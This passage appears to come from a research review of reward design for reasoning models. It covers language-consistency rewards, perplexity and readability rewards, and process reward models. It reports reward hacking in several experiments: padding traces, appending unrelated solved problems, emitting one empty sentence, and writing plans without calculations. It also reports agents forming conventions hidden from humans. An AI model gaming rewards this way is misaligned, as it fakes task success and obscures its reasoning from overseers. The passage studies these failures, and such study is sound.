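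That conclusion rests on a comparison with the models before reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect of the language reward requires comparing M-Thinker with a model that had the same training without it. After one round, the language reward lowered the smaller M-Thinker's accuracy by 14.6 points, from 50.2% to 35.6%. Without the reward, every solution to a question in the five training languages failed the language check. When neither model was trained with the bonus for matching an English solution, the language reward lowered accuracy by 18.3 points, from 50.0% to 31.7%.

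For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap after one round was smaller, with M-Thinker at 57.2% and the model rewarded only for correctness at 65.9%. A second round raised M-Thinker to 61.8%, but the correctness-only model had no second round, so the accuracy loss is probably larger than the remaining gap of 4 points.

Zhang and colleagues' preferred measure hides much of the accuracy loss because it counts an answer only if it is right and the whole solution is in the language of the question. A model that answers every Japanese question correctly in English scores zero. The measure makes sense for a Japanese reader who needs to follow the working, but it can't show how much accuracy that reader gives up to do so. Fan and colleagues also rely mainly on this measure.

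With the small bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still switched to other languages for all five training languages. With the larger model, the bonus worked in every language except Korean.

| Language of question | Solutions wholly in that language | Accuracy with small bonus | Accuracy with correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 99.1% | 61.5% | 66.8% |
| French | 99.5% | 57.9% | 65.7% |
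| Thai | 90.2% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| Korean | 0.0% | 66.9% | 65.2% |

The model and the reward are the same in every row. Accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points in the four languages where the model reasoned in the target language. It didn't do so in Korean, and accuracy there didn't fall. This is further evidence that reasoning in the target language causes the loss, since a reward that damaged training in general should have lowered accuracy in Korean too.

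The Japanese and Thai rows are puzzling because their gaps are larger than 0.11, so by the earlier calculation English should have earned a higher average reward. One possible explanation is GRPO's scaling of advantages, which gives even a small bonus a large influence in uniform groups. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning probably failed in Korean because the model had almost no Korean solutions to reinforce. Before this training, fewer than 2.5% of its solutions to Korean questions were wholly in Korean. However, a shortage of target-language solutions can't be the only cause of failure. After fine-tuning on examples, the smaller model answered about half of the French questions wholly in French, and the small bonus still didn't keep it answering in French.

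### Eleven languages and nine models

Dobler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, on logic and maths tasks in 11 languages. For each combination, they rewarded either English reasoning or reasoning in the language of the prompt, which they call native reasoning. They used native rewards only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were in that language. Both rewards usually produced the intended language. On the training languages, 90.7% of the English-reward models' solutions were in English, and 94.9% of the native-reward models' solutions were in the native language.

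English reasoning was more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Dobler and colleagues note that earlier studies, which forced models to reason in languages they had little or no training in, found losses of ten points or more. They suggest that sustained training in the native language partly explains the difference.

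These figures are not directly comparable with the losses in the Ukrainian study or in M-Thinker. Both sets of models in the comparison had a language reward, so the gap shows how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in the native language rather than English, not how much they lose under either reward compared with having none. If models without a language reward would mostly reason in English, the loss from a native-language reward should be close to this gap. If they would do better by choosing a language for each problem, the loss would be larger.

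In a few languages, two of the models kept reasoning in the prompt's language despite the reward for English, and their accuracy was close to that of the native-reward models. Accuracy improved where the English reward did change the language. The reward therefore seems to have helped only when it changed the language of the trace. Similarly, the small bonus in M-Thinker reduced accuracy only when it changed the trace's language.

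The averages also hide some bad failures. When Dobler and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on Swahili prompts with a native reward, it became much worse at easy maths problems than before training, but with an English reward it improved. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern with Bengali, though not with Swahili. However, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 14.1 points on hard maths problems in its training language even with an English reward, mostly in runs whose prompts did not include English. A developer who checked only the average, or only the tasks used in training, would miss these losses. Each run used a single random seed, so the pattern across many models is more trustworthy than the result for any one combination.

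### Why the cost varies

Weak reasoning in the target language explains most of the variation. Large losses tend to occur in languages with less text in the models' training data. The collapse study shows that how well a model handles a language matters more than the language alone. After training for correctness, Llama-3.2-3B stopped using Ukrainian almost entirely but kept 84% of its words in Thai, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept 99% of its words in Ukrainian and only 8% in Thai. OLMo2-1B, whose training data were overwhelmingly English, drifted into English in all five test languages. A reward for Ukrainian would therefore have had far more drift to prevent in Llama than in Qwen.

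Larger models may lose less accuracy, but there is little evidence for this. M-Thinker lost less at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. But OLMo-2-7B collapsed into English just as its smaller relative did, so a larger model with the same bias in its training data isn't necessarily less likely to collapse. None of these experiments involved a model near the current frontier, and strong models may reason about equally well in many more languages.

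Harder tasks widen the gap between languages. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on easy Korean problems, 94.0% of its words on the easy test were Korean. After the researchers added harder problems to the training set, that figure fell to 14.5%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on the easy test and from 27.1% to 46.7% on a harder one. Part of the gain on the harder test presumably came from practice on harder problems. But a version of the model that learned by imitating Korean solutions to the same harder problems reached only 30.9% on that test. Imitation is a different training method, so the lower score could be due to the method, the language, or both.

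The reward lowers accuracy only slightly when there is little drift to prevent. The same Qwen model, trained on the easy Korean problems, scored 31.5% on a Korean test of general knowledge without a language reward and 31.0% with one. The share of Korean words rose only from 71.6% to 75.2%.

The reward may even improve accuracy outside the subject of training. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multilingual maths, then tested it on other subjects. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam covering many fields, the model scored 35.9% before this training, 21.0% after plain GRPO, and 39.9% after GRPO with an added language reward. The language reward also did better than plain GRPO on two of three commonsense tests and worse on the third. The large difference on MMLU-ProX calls for some caution, because an exact-match test may mark a right answer wrong if the model phrases it in English.

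The form of the reward can have little effect on accuracy, as long as the reward changes the language. The share and threshold rewards led to almost identical accuracy in Ukrainian. However, a strict reward can leave the model with little to learn from. If a model seldom reasons correctly in Swahili, nearly every solution earns zero under LANG's product.

Fan and colleagues address this by giving the model hints. At first, each training prompt includes a full solution in the right language, written by a stronger model. The hint then shortens on a cosine schedule and disappears earlier for languages in which the model already succeeds often. The schedule matters because, in a pilot experiment with permanent hints, the model earned more reward during training than one trained with plain GRPO but did worse on tests, where it had no hints.

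With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.6% of questions correctly and in the right language on MMATH, a multilingual maths test, compared with 26.3% for GRPO with an ordinary language reward. Before training, it answered 23.8% correctly, counting answers in any language. A model can therefore improve overall while keeping to the user's language. How much more it would have improved in English remains unclear, except on questions that were already in English. On those, plain GRPO scored 30.9% and GRPO with the language reward scored 30.2%, so the reward lowered the score by only 0.7 percentage points in the model's strongest language.

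M-Thinker addresses the same weakness by having a judge model give solutions in other languages a bonus for following the steps of an English one. This recovered about 4 of the 18 points that the smaller model had lost. The gain depended on a capable judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, their combined measure of accuracy and consistency was lower than with no bonus.

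The choice of target language may matter more than any of these refinements. A Ukrainian student needs a trace in Ukrainian, and providing one lowers accuracy. An overseer who checks traces for misbehaviour may find English just as useful. For that purpose, a reward for consistent English would avoid much of the accuracy loss, and the student could read a translation. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a similar compromise, in which the model reasons without a language constraint and then writes a short explanation in the user's language. But the student would then read only an account of the reasoning, which may leave things out.

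### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

A consistency reward could also reduce accuracy by preventing a model from switching languages when doing so would help. Even a model that reasons perfectly well in English might benefit from moving into Chinese for part of a problem. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe conflicting evidence from earlier work in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. DeepSeek's slight loss of performance suggests that mixing helps, whereas Xie and colleagues found that responses to logic puzzles were more accurate when they did not mix languages.

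The second finding is a correlation and could mislead, because mixing tended to increase with difficulty in Wang and colleagues' own data. They measured mixing by entropy, which is zero for a trace in one language and rises as the text spreads more evenly over several. For one large model distilled from R1, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary maths to 0.39 on college maths. It also tended to rise as logic puzzles involved more characters. Harder problems also produce more mistakes, so mixed traces could be less accurate even if mixing did no harm. A reward that suppresses mixing also removes this clue to a problem's difficulty.

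To test whether the script a model reasons in affects its accuracy, Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a chosen script during the reasoning, then let the model write its final answer freely. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy. In Hindi, switching to Latin script produced a relative improvement of 44% to 115%, depending on the model. The native script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese, keeping to the native script did about as well as no restriction, and forcing the other script lowered accuracy.

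These results suggest that the benefit comes from reasoning in a strong language rather than from mixing languages. If freedom to mix were the main benefit, the unrestricted models should have done best, but for Hindi, models restricted to one script did better. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them. However, the experiment uses script as a rough stand-in for language, and Latin script covers English, French and many others. It also blocks tokens in finished models, which never trained under that restriction. A model trained with a language reward could learn to manage better, as Dobler and colleagues' smaller losses suggest.

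Other researchers have found benefits in choosing the reasoning language to suit the problem. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, compared English and non-English reasoning by the same model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school maths. On roughly 3% to 9% of problems, depending on the language, the non-English attempt succeeded and the English one failed. The change of language doesn't necessarily explain all of these successes, because a second attempt in English would also have solved some of the problems that the first one missed.

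Ye and colleagues then trained models to choose a language for each question, based on which of the two attempts had produced the better answer. On the easier maths test, most Qwen3 models gained about one point, and the largest gained only 0.45. Gains were often larger on questions about food, customs and other cultural knowledge, with Qwen3-4B gaining 4.4 points on one test and 1.9 on another. The questions in both cultural tests were in English, so a reward for matching the question's language would have penalised every switch to a language associated with the relevant culture.

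The clearest evidence that varying the language of solutions helps during training comes from *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its version of GRPO samples five solutions to each maths problem, one with no language restriction and four in randomly chosen languages. The comparison model trained on the same multilingual problems but wrote all its solutions in English. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.6% on English tests when trained with varied solution languages, compared with 66.8% when trained with English solutions only. Across all languages, the averages were 56.6% and 54.2%. Llama3-8B gained about 1.7 points on both averages.

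Because Wu and colleagues chose the languages at random, their experiment can show that variety caused an improvement, at least under their settings. A strict language-consistency reward would suppress that variety by penalising about four of the five solutions. But the researchers asked for each of those four in a single language, so the benefit seems to come from exploring a problem in several ways across a group. The result is therefore little evidence about switching languages in the middle of a trace. DeepSeek's ablation remains the most direct test of such switching in training, and the loss there was slight and confined to coding.

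## What happens when low perplexity or a readability formula is rewarded?

Unlike a language count, perplexity and readability formulas depend on the wording of a text. But a model can improve either score without making its reasoning easier to follow, and it can lower perplexity just by writing more.

### How extra text lowers perplexity

The perplexity of a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

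where p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a trace has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10, as though the scoring model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens every time. Now add ten predictable tokens to the end, each with a probability of 0.9. The average of −log p falls from 2.30 to 1.20, and perplexity falls to about 3.3. The original ten tokens are exactly as surprising as they were. With 90 predictable tokens instead of ten, perplexity would be about 1.4.

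Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them removes this incentive but creates the opposite one, because every token lowers the total and the shortest trace scores best.

In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on every task, but nobody had optimised that text for low perplexity. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) defines readability as (400 − perplexity) / 400, where the perplexity comes from GPT-2, an old and small language model. *GFRIEND* (2025) already uses perplexity in training, and gives more weight to chains of thought with lower perplexity when a model learns from preferences.

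### Repetitive text scores well

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested several ways of making a language model write about a chosen topic, such as carrots. They measured the perplexity of the results with a separate model of 13 billion parameters. Five of their examples show the problem:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
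| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The nonsense has the best score and a grammatical question has the worst. The question scores badly partly because it is short and gives the scoring model little context, and partly because "carrot" is an unexpected word there.

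Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with a judge's fluency ratings. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. This sample is an unusually difficult test for perplexity because some of the methods made models repeat themselves a great deal, and the correlation would probably be higher on ordinary reasoning traces. Macocco and colleagues suggest that developers could try maximising the simpler measure during training, but a model could then get a perfect score by listing unrelated words, each used once.

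Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) found more mixed evidence in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*. They looked for runs of six tokens in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. About 21% of these runs partly repeated the prompt, and 41% matched the training data exactly, with some overlap between the two groups. The most common matches included licensing terms and web-page code. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most likely tokens. When the researchers lowered it from 0.7 to 0.2, the number of such runs on genetics rose from 1,337 to 8,787 and the text became more repetitive, but the share of runs that repeated the prompt fell from about 29% to 8%. Repetition and stock phrases can therefore both lower perplexity, but plenty of highly predictable text contains neither.

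Reasoning models seem especially prone to repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested open models on competition maths problems and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long passage at least 20 times. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always chose its most likely token, it looped in 30% of its answers, ranging from 13% on the easiest problems to 51% on the hardest. The paper partly attributes this to the difficulty of learning which step comes next. A model that can't tell the right step from several plausible ones spreads its probability among them, so restating a known fact becomes the most likely option. Each repetition then makes another more likely.

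Rewarding low perplexity would favour likely tokens, as some decoding methods do, although training a model to write such tokens differs from choosing them from a finished model. The reward would penalise a surprising step that solves a problem more than it would penalise restating the problem for the tenth time.

### An early test of rewarding likely English

Researchers tried language-model rewards well before reasoning models existed, to address a similar problem. When two programs cooperate through English messages and get a reward only for success, they soon stop writing proper English.

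Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied the effect of rewarding low perplexity in a pair of translation models. The first model translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both learned from the quality of the German. The researchers then added a second reward for the first model, equal to the log-likelihood of its English under a separate language model. In a further version, they also rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

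| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With likelihood reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With likelihood and picture rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The likelihood reward recovered more than half of the lost English score and also improved the German, but most of the recovery was in grammar. Where a human translation contained a full stop, the first model included one 36% of the time without the likelihood reward and 84% of the time with it. For nouns, the figure rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. In one example, an old man in a black jacket became an old man in a jacket, followed by stray quotation marks. Quotation marks were common in the training text of the language model that scored the translations, so the translator had learned to produce them too.

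Some words also changed meaning. One model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, though nothing in the training data linked the two, and its partner model still produced the correct German translation. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps most often without the likelihood reward, sometimes with it, and not at all after adding the picture reward.

Training without the picture reward also produced a Goodhart effect. The English was slightly more likely under the language model but further from the French sentence's meaning. Even with a better language model, which Lee and colleagues trained on three datasets combined, adding the picture reward raised the English score from 23.6 to 24.8.

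### Why a KL penalty is different

A KL penalty resembles a perplexity reward, because both use a reference model's probabilities to judge the text. But the penalty has an extra term:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(z)] − E[log π_ref(z)]

The averages are over the traces z that the model π writes. The second term acts like a likelihood reward because the penalty shrinks as the traces become more likely under the reference model. The first term grows as π concentrates on fewer traces, so it discourages the model from writing only the most predictable traces.

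Suppose the reference model writes trace A 60% of the time and trace B 40% of the time. A likelihood reward is highest if the trained model always writes A. The KL penalty is zero if the model keeps the 60–40 split and 0.51 if it always writes A.

This protects the variety of the text, but it doesn't make the text clearer. If training combines a correctness reward C with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

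π*(z) ∝ π_ref(z) × exp(C(z) / β)

Every correct solution has the same C, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the reference model wrote nine muddled correct solutions for each clear one, the trained model will too. At best, a KL penalty can therefore keep text about as readable as the reference model's. The penalty can't guarantee even that if the developer keeps replacing the reference with newer versions of the model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

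In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker model described one of two pictures, and a listener had to work out which. The speaker started as an ordinary captioning model and then learned from the listener's success. Without a KL penalty, its output degenerated into "camping camping", and the average log-probability of its messages under a language model fell from about −9 to −442. With the penalty, the average was −12 and the speaker produced grammatical sentences, but they could still be false, such as "mike is sitting on the tent" when Mike was not on the tent.

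Human listeners chose the right picture 62% of the time without the penalty and 69% with it. With captions from the original captioning model, which had never trained on the game and wasn't shown the second picture, they chose correctly 78% of the time. The penalty therefore repaired most of the damage to grammar but less than half of the damage to human understanding. Lazaridou and colleagues then left the original model unchanged and trained a separate component to choose among 20 of its captions, which raised human success to as much as 86%.

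Fluent text can still lose its meaning. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. As training changed more of the speaker and listener, the trained listener's success at picking that picture rose from 88% to 96%, while human success fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right one, because the speaker and listener had developed a convention that no human knew about. Measuring perplexity could not have revealed this, since people had written all the captions.

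### Short sentences and the Flesch-Kincaid formula

Readability formulas are older and cruder than perplexity. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A model can lower the grade by adding full stops. Splitting a 20-word sentence into four five-word fragments lowers it by almost six grades without changing a word. The formula also doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense. It scores "Ear illusions.", a complete sentence from GPT-5's reasoning, at about a ninth-grade level.

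In *Keep it Simple* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade in a reward for simplifying news stories. Their simplicity score combined the grade with how common the words were. Their fluency score depended partly on likelihood under a language model. A third score measured how many words removed from the original story another model could fill in after reading the simplified version. An earlier system, in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), had added its scores for simplicity, relevance and fluency. Laban and colleagues multiplied theirs, so that high scores on some could not offset a very low score on another.

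When they left out the fluency score, the model learned to break its text into fragments, including "The of.." and "captured by. The rover." By most automatic measures this was an improvement:

| | Full reward | No fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Flesch-Kincaid grade than the original | 100% | 99% |
| Lower Lexile grade than the original | 72% | 95% |
| Information kept | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| SARI (overlap with human simplifications) | 0.709 | 0.718 |

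The Lexile result is the most worrying. Laban and colleagues could not use Lexile, a commercial readability measure, in training because its code is not public, so it should have been an independent check. But Lexile also depends on sentence length and word frequency, so the same fragments received misleadingly good scores. Keeping a metric out of the reward helps little if it has the same weaknesses as a metric in the reward.

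Laban and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit flaws in a fluency score based on a fixed language model, for example by changing capital letters. They therefore added a second model, which learned to distinguish the simplifier's output from real news paragraphs, and retrained it after every 2,000 examples. They also set the whole reward to zero if the output was less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, or if it named a person, place or organisation that the original did not.

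They also limited how much the model could gain from each score, which is a sensible precaution against extremal Goodhart effects. The simplicity scores had targets taken from human simplifications. For example, a story at grade 11 had a target reduction of 3.6 grades. The language-model score reached its maximum once the output was as likely as the original, so making the text even more predictable did not increase the reward.

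With all these restraints, the system did help readers. In a test with 244 usable submissions, people took an average of 143 seconds to answer questions about its stories, compared with 174 seconds for the originals. Some of the gain came from shortening the stories. Adjusted for length, the speedup was only 6%, compared with 15% for stories that professional writers had simplified. The system also introduced errors. In a sentence about 70 planned summer camps, it changed "54 were held virtually" to "54 were held mostly".

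Laban and colleagues worked with news stories, so they could compare each output with an original that had the right content and a sensible length. A new chain of thought has no original, which makes it much harder to set a target or notice that something is missing.

### Tests on chains of thought

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on reasoning in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained small Qwen models on maths problems without telling them which answers were right. One reward was the average log-probability per token of the model's own output, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity as scored by the same model. Adding predictable text can raise this average, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model soon learned to write overlong solutions, while its performance fell. When the reward was instead the total log-probability, which each added token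 lowers, a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions rapidly became shorter and its accuracy collapsed.

Another of their experiments used a fixed scorer, as a readability reward probably would. The score was self-certainty, which measures how far a model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. After about 100 updates, the model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Its score rose, its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This is the failure from the worked example above in practice, though with a score related to perplexity rather than perplexity itself.

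Rewards of this kind don't always fail. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploit when the scorer was the current version of the model instead of a fixed copy, and the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. When they gave self-certainty and correctness equal weight, accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for correctness alone. That suggests a correctness reward can prevent accuracy from collapsing, but they didn't report whether people found the solutions easier to read.

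Other researchers have found similar failures when they reward a model's confidence, which can make answers either longer or shorter. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), rewards for low average uncertainty led a small model to pad its maths solutions with repetitive text, while a reward for total probability made them too brief. But in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), rewards for certainty, including one for low average uncertainty per token, made answers to programming problems shorter. A developer who guards only against padding could miss answers that are too short.

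No published experiment seems to have rewarded a current reasoning model for both correctness and low perplexity under a separate, fixed language model, and then asked readers whether the traces improved. The case against such a reward rests on the known behaviour of perplexity, on older systems and on these experiments with related scores in small models. This evidence gives reason to expect padding or repetition under a strong, uncapped reward, but it doesn't show how a large model would respond to a capped reward combined with a correctness reward.

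Such an experiment would also need a comparison run without the perplexity reward. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training only for correctness makes a model's responses more predictable to the model it started from. A fall in perplexity during training may therefore not be caused by the perplexity reward.

### Perplexity of the answer

Some recent methods reward low perplexity in the answer instead of the reasoning. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a reasoning trace for raising the model's probability of the correct answer. If the trace raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the answer's perplexity falls from 5 to 1.25, and *OPERA* rewards the trace for the difference. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) compares the log-perplexity of an answer with and without the reasoning before it, and adds a bonus of at most 0.002 to the reward on maths tasks.

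These rewards measure how useful a text is to the model, so they don't reward the simplest kind of padding, which is filler that doesn't improve the answer. But they don't measure clarity. A line of private shorthand that leads the model to the right answer would score as well as a full explanation that does the same, and better than a clear explanation that helped the model less.

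## What do models write when a judge scores their reasoning?

A judge can assess clarity more directly than perplexity does, because a developer can ask it whether a person could follow the trace. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the question, the trace and some instructions, then returns a score, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Developers train a process reward model specifically to score the individual steps of a solution. A program first splits the trace into steps, usually at blank lines or at tags that the reasoning model has learned to write.

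The developer then has to choose how to combine the step scores, and averaging them lets the model raise its score by adding filler. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one, and a solution has four steps, one of them wrong. The average is 0.75. If the model adds twelve trivial correct steps, such as restating the question or noting that 2 + 2 = 4, the average rises to 15/16, or about 0.94, although the mistake is still there. Filler can raise a language-consistency reward in the same way, by reducing the proportion of foreign words.

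| Trace | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one wrong | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| The same steps plus twelve trivial correct ones | 0.94 | 15 | 0 |
| Four correct steps | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One sentence that claims nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the step scores is the worst choice, because a padded wrong solution beats a short correct one by 15 to 4. With an average, padding brings a wrong solution's score close to a correct one's but never above it. If the lowest step score sets the reward, padding doesn't help at all, but an empty sentence scores as well as a full solution because it contains no mistake. Models have exploited all of these weaknesses during training, mostly under scorers meant to measure correctness rather than readability.

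### Mistakes in fluent text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how two process reward models with 7 billion parameters respond to changes in style and in logic. They had GPT-4o alter thousands of maths solutions or their questions, and recorded how much each score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. A good scorer should ignore a change of wording and react strongly to a change that breaks the argument.

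| Change | Average effect on Qwen's score | Average effect on Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

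Both scorers passed the style test but had serious gaps on logic. Qwen gave a solution nearly the same score with or without the question. Adding unfounded assumptions barely changed Skywork's scores, though some of these assumptions may have done little harm. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers were greater than 20 and left the rest of the step unchanged. The results for unrelated questions are unclear. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably catching the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but Qwen's average score fell more.

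Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models work mainly as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. That seems about right for Skywork but too strong for Qwen, which penalised changed numbers heavily. GPT-4o wrote every variant in good English, so the test shows that the scorers miss many errors in fluent text. It doesn't show that they score a fluent mistake above a clumsy correct argument, because it included no clumsy correct arguments.

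They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using step scores from process reward models as the only reward. The paper's main result is rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two training runs failed in different ways.

In one run, the reward was the last-step estimate from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, which estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from the Qwen scorer. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stop.

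The reward rose a lot while accuracy hardly moved, which is worrying. The low accuracy alone is not surprising, since a model this small would probably solve few AIME problems under any reward.

To find out how much of Skywork's higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the maths. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may reflect better reasoning, but it could equally come from features that rephrasing leaves in place, such as the number of steps or the amount of algebra.

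The 43% figure applies to one scorer and one small model. In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 for solutions from a model trained to score well on it. Part of the difference may be due to the size of the scorer, which had 7 billion parameters in the first test and 1.5 billion in the second. Goodhart's law would also predict a difference, since ordinary solutions seldom contain the particular phrasing that a scorer overrates, while training selects for it. A developer who tests a judge on ordinary traces could find no stylistic bias and still run into one during training.

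### Extra steps and extra problems

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of padding. Their main scorer was a 14-billion-parameter model that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then marks the final answer right or wrong. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 maths problems without giving the scorer the correct answers.

One of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. The training reward and the number of steps both rose steadily, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the reward designs they tested with this scorer. On one problem about number bases, the model wrote 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70. The early one converted each number to base 10 in a single step, while the later one opened with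 "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used" and then took three steps per number.

The incentive to write more steps was tiny. If the scorer marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 0.947 to 0.974, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. If it marks no step wrong, more steps add nothing. Such a small difference may have affected training because GRPO's scaling magnified it in groups where every solution got the same verdict.

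Another design applied the reward selectively. If a solution failed, training made only the steps marked wrong less likely, and if it succeeded, training made only the steps marked correct more likely. This design had the best accuracy of those tested, averaging 44.0% across three maths benchmarks. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even faster than before. The scorer handled long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, so training did little to discourage long solutions that failed.

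Rahman and colleagues also saw a much cruder exploit when they left out their format rules. The model would fail to solve the assigned problem, then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it had to work out how many minutes a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a matrix by −½, and did so again. The scorer gave the whole response 1.0. Under scorers that judged each step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Under a scorer that judged only the answer, this did not happen until about step 400. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same behavior under their reward for self-certainty.

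The remedy was to reward a response only if it had exactly one answer, in the right format, with nothing after it. With these rules and the final verdict as the only reward, training went well, and the model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the correct answers. So a learned scorer can be a good training reward even without known answers. However, the format rules only deal with text after the answer, and they were also in force in the run where the number of steps rose from 19 to 39.

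### Plans, single steps and empty answers

Models can also raise a step score by writing less. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with a process reward model that had learned from human ratings of individual steps. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. In one example, a response had three planning steps, which scored well, and then six solution steps, some of which contained errors and scored badly. Training on these summed rewards made the planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely.

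The model learned to write plans without solving the problems. Given a sum of three trigonometric terms to calculate, it produced seven titled steps that named useful identities. The last one described adding up the results to get the final value, but the earlier ones hadn't calculated any. Performance collapsed at about training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

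Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. They did this by multiplying each step's score rᵢ by a weight that is largest for the worst step:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

With T set to 0.1, as in their main experiments, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. In the example of four steps with one wrong, the weighted scores add up to about 0.0001. Adding twelve trivial steps raises the total to only 0.0007, so padding no longer gains much. Steps after the worst one get almost no credit or blame.

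With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best version trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only correct answers were rewarded. Combining step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%.

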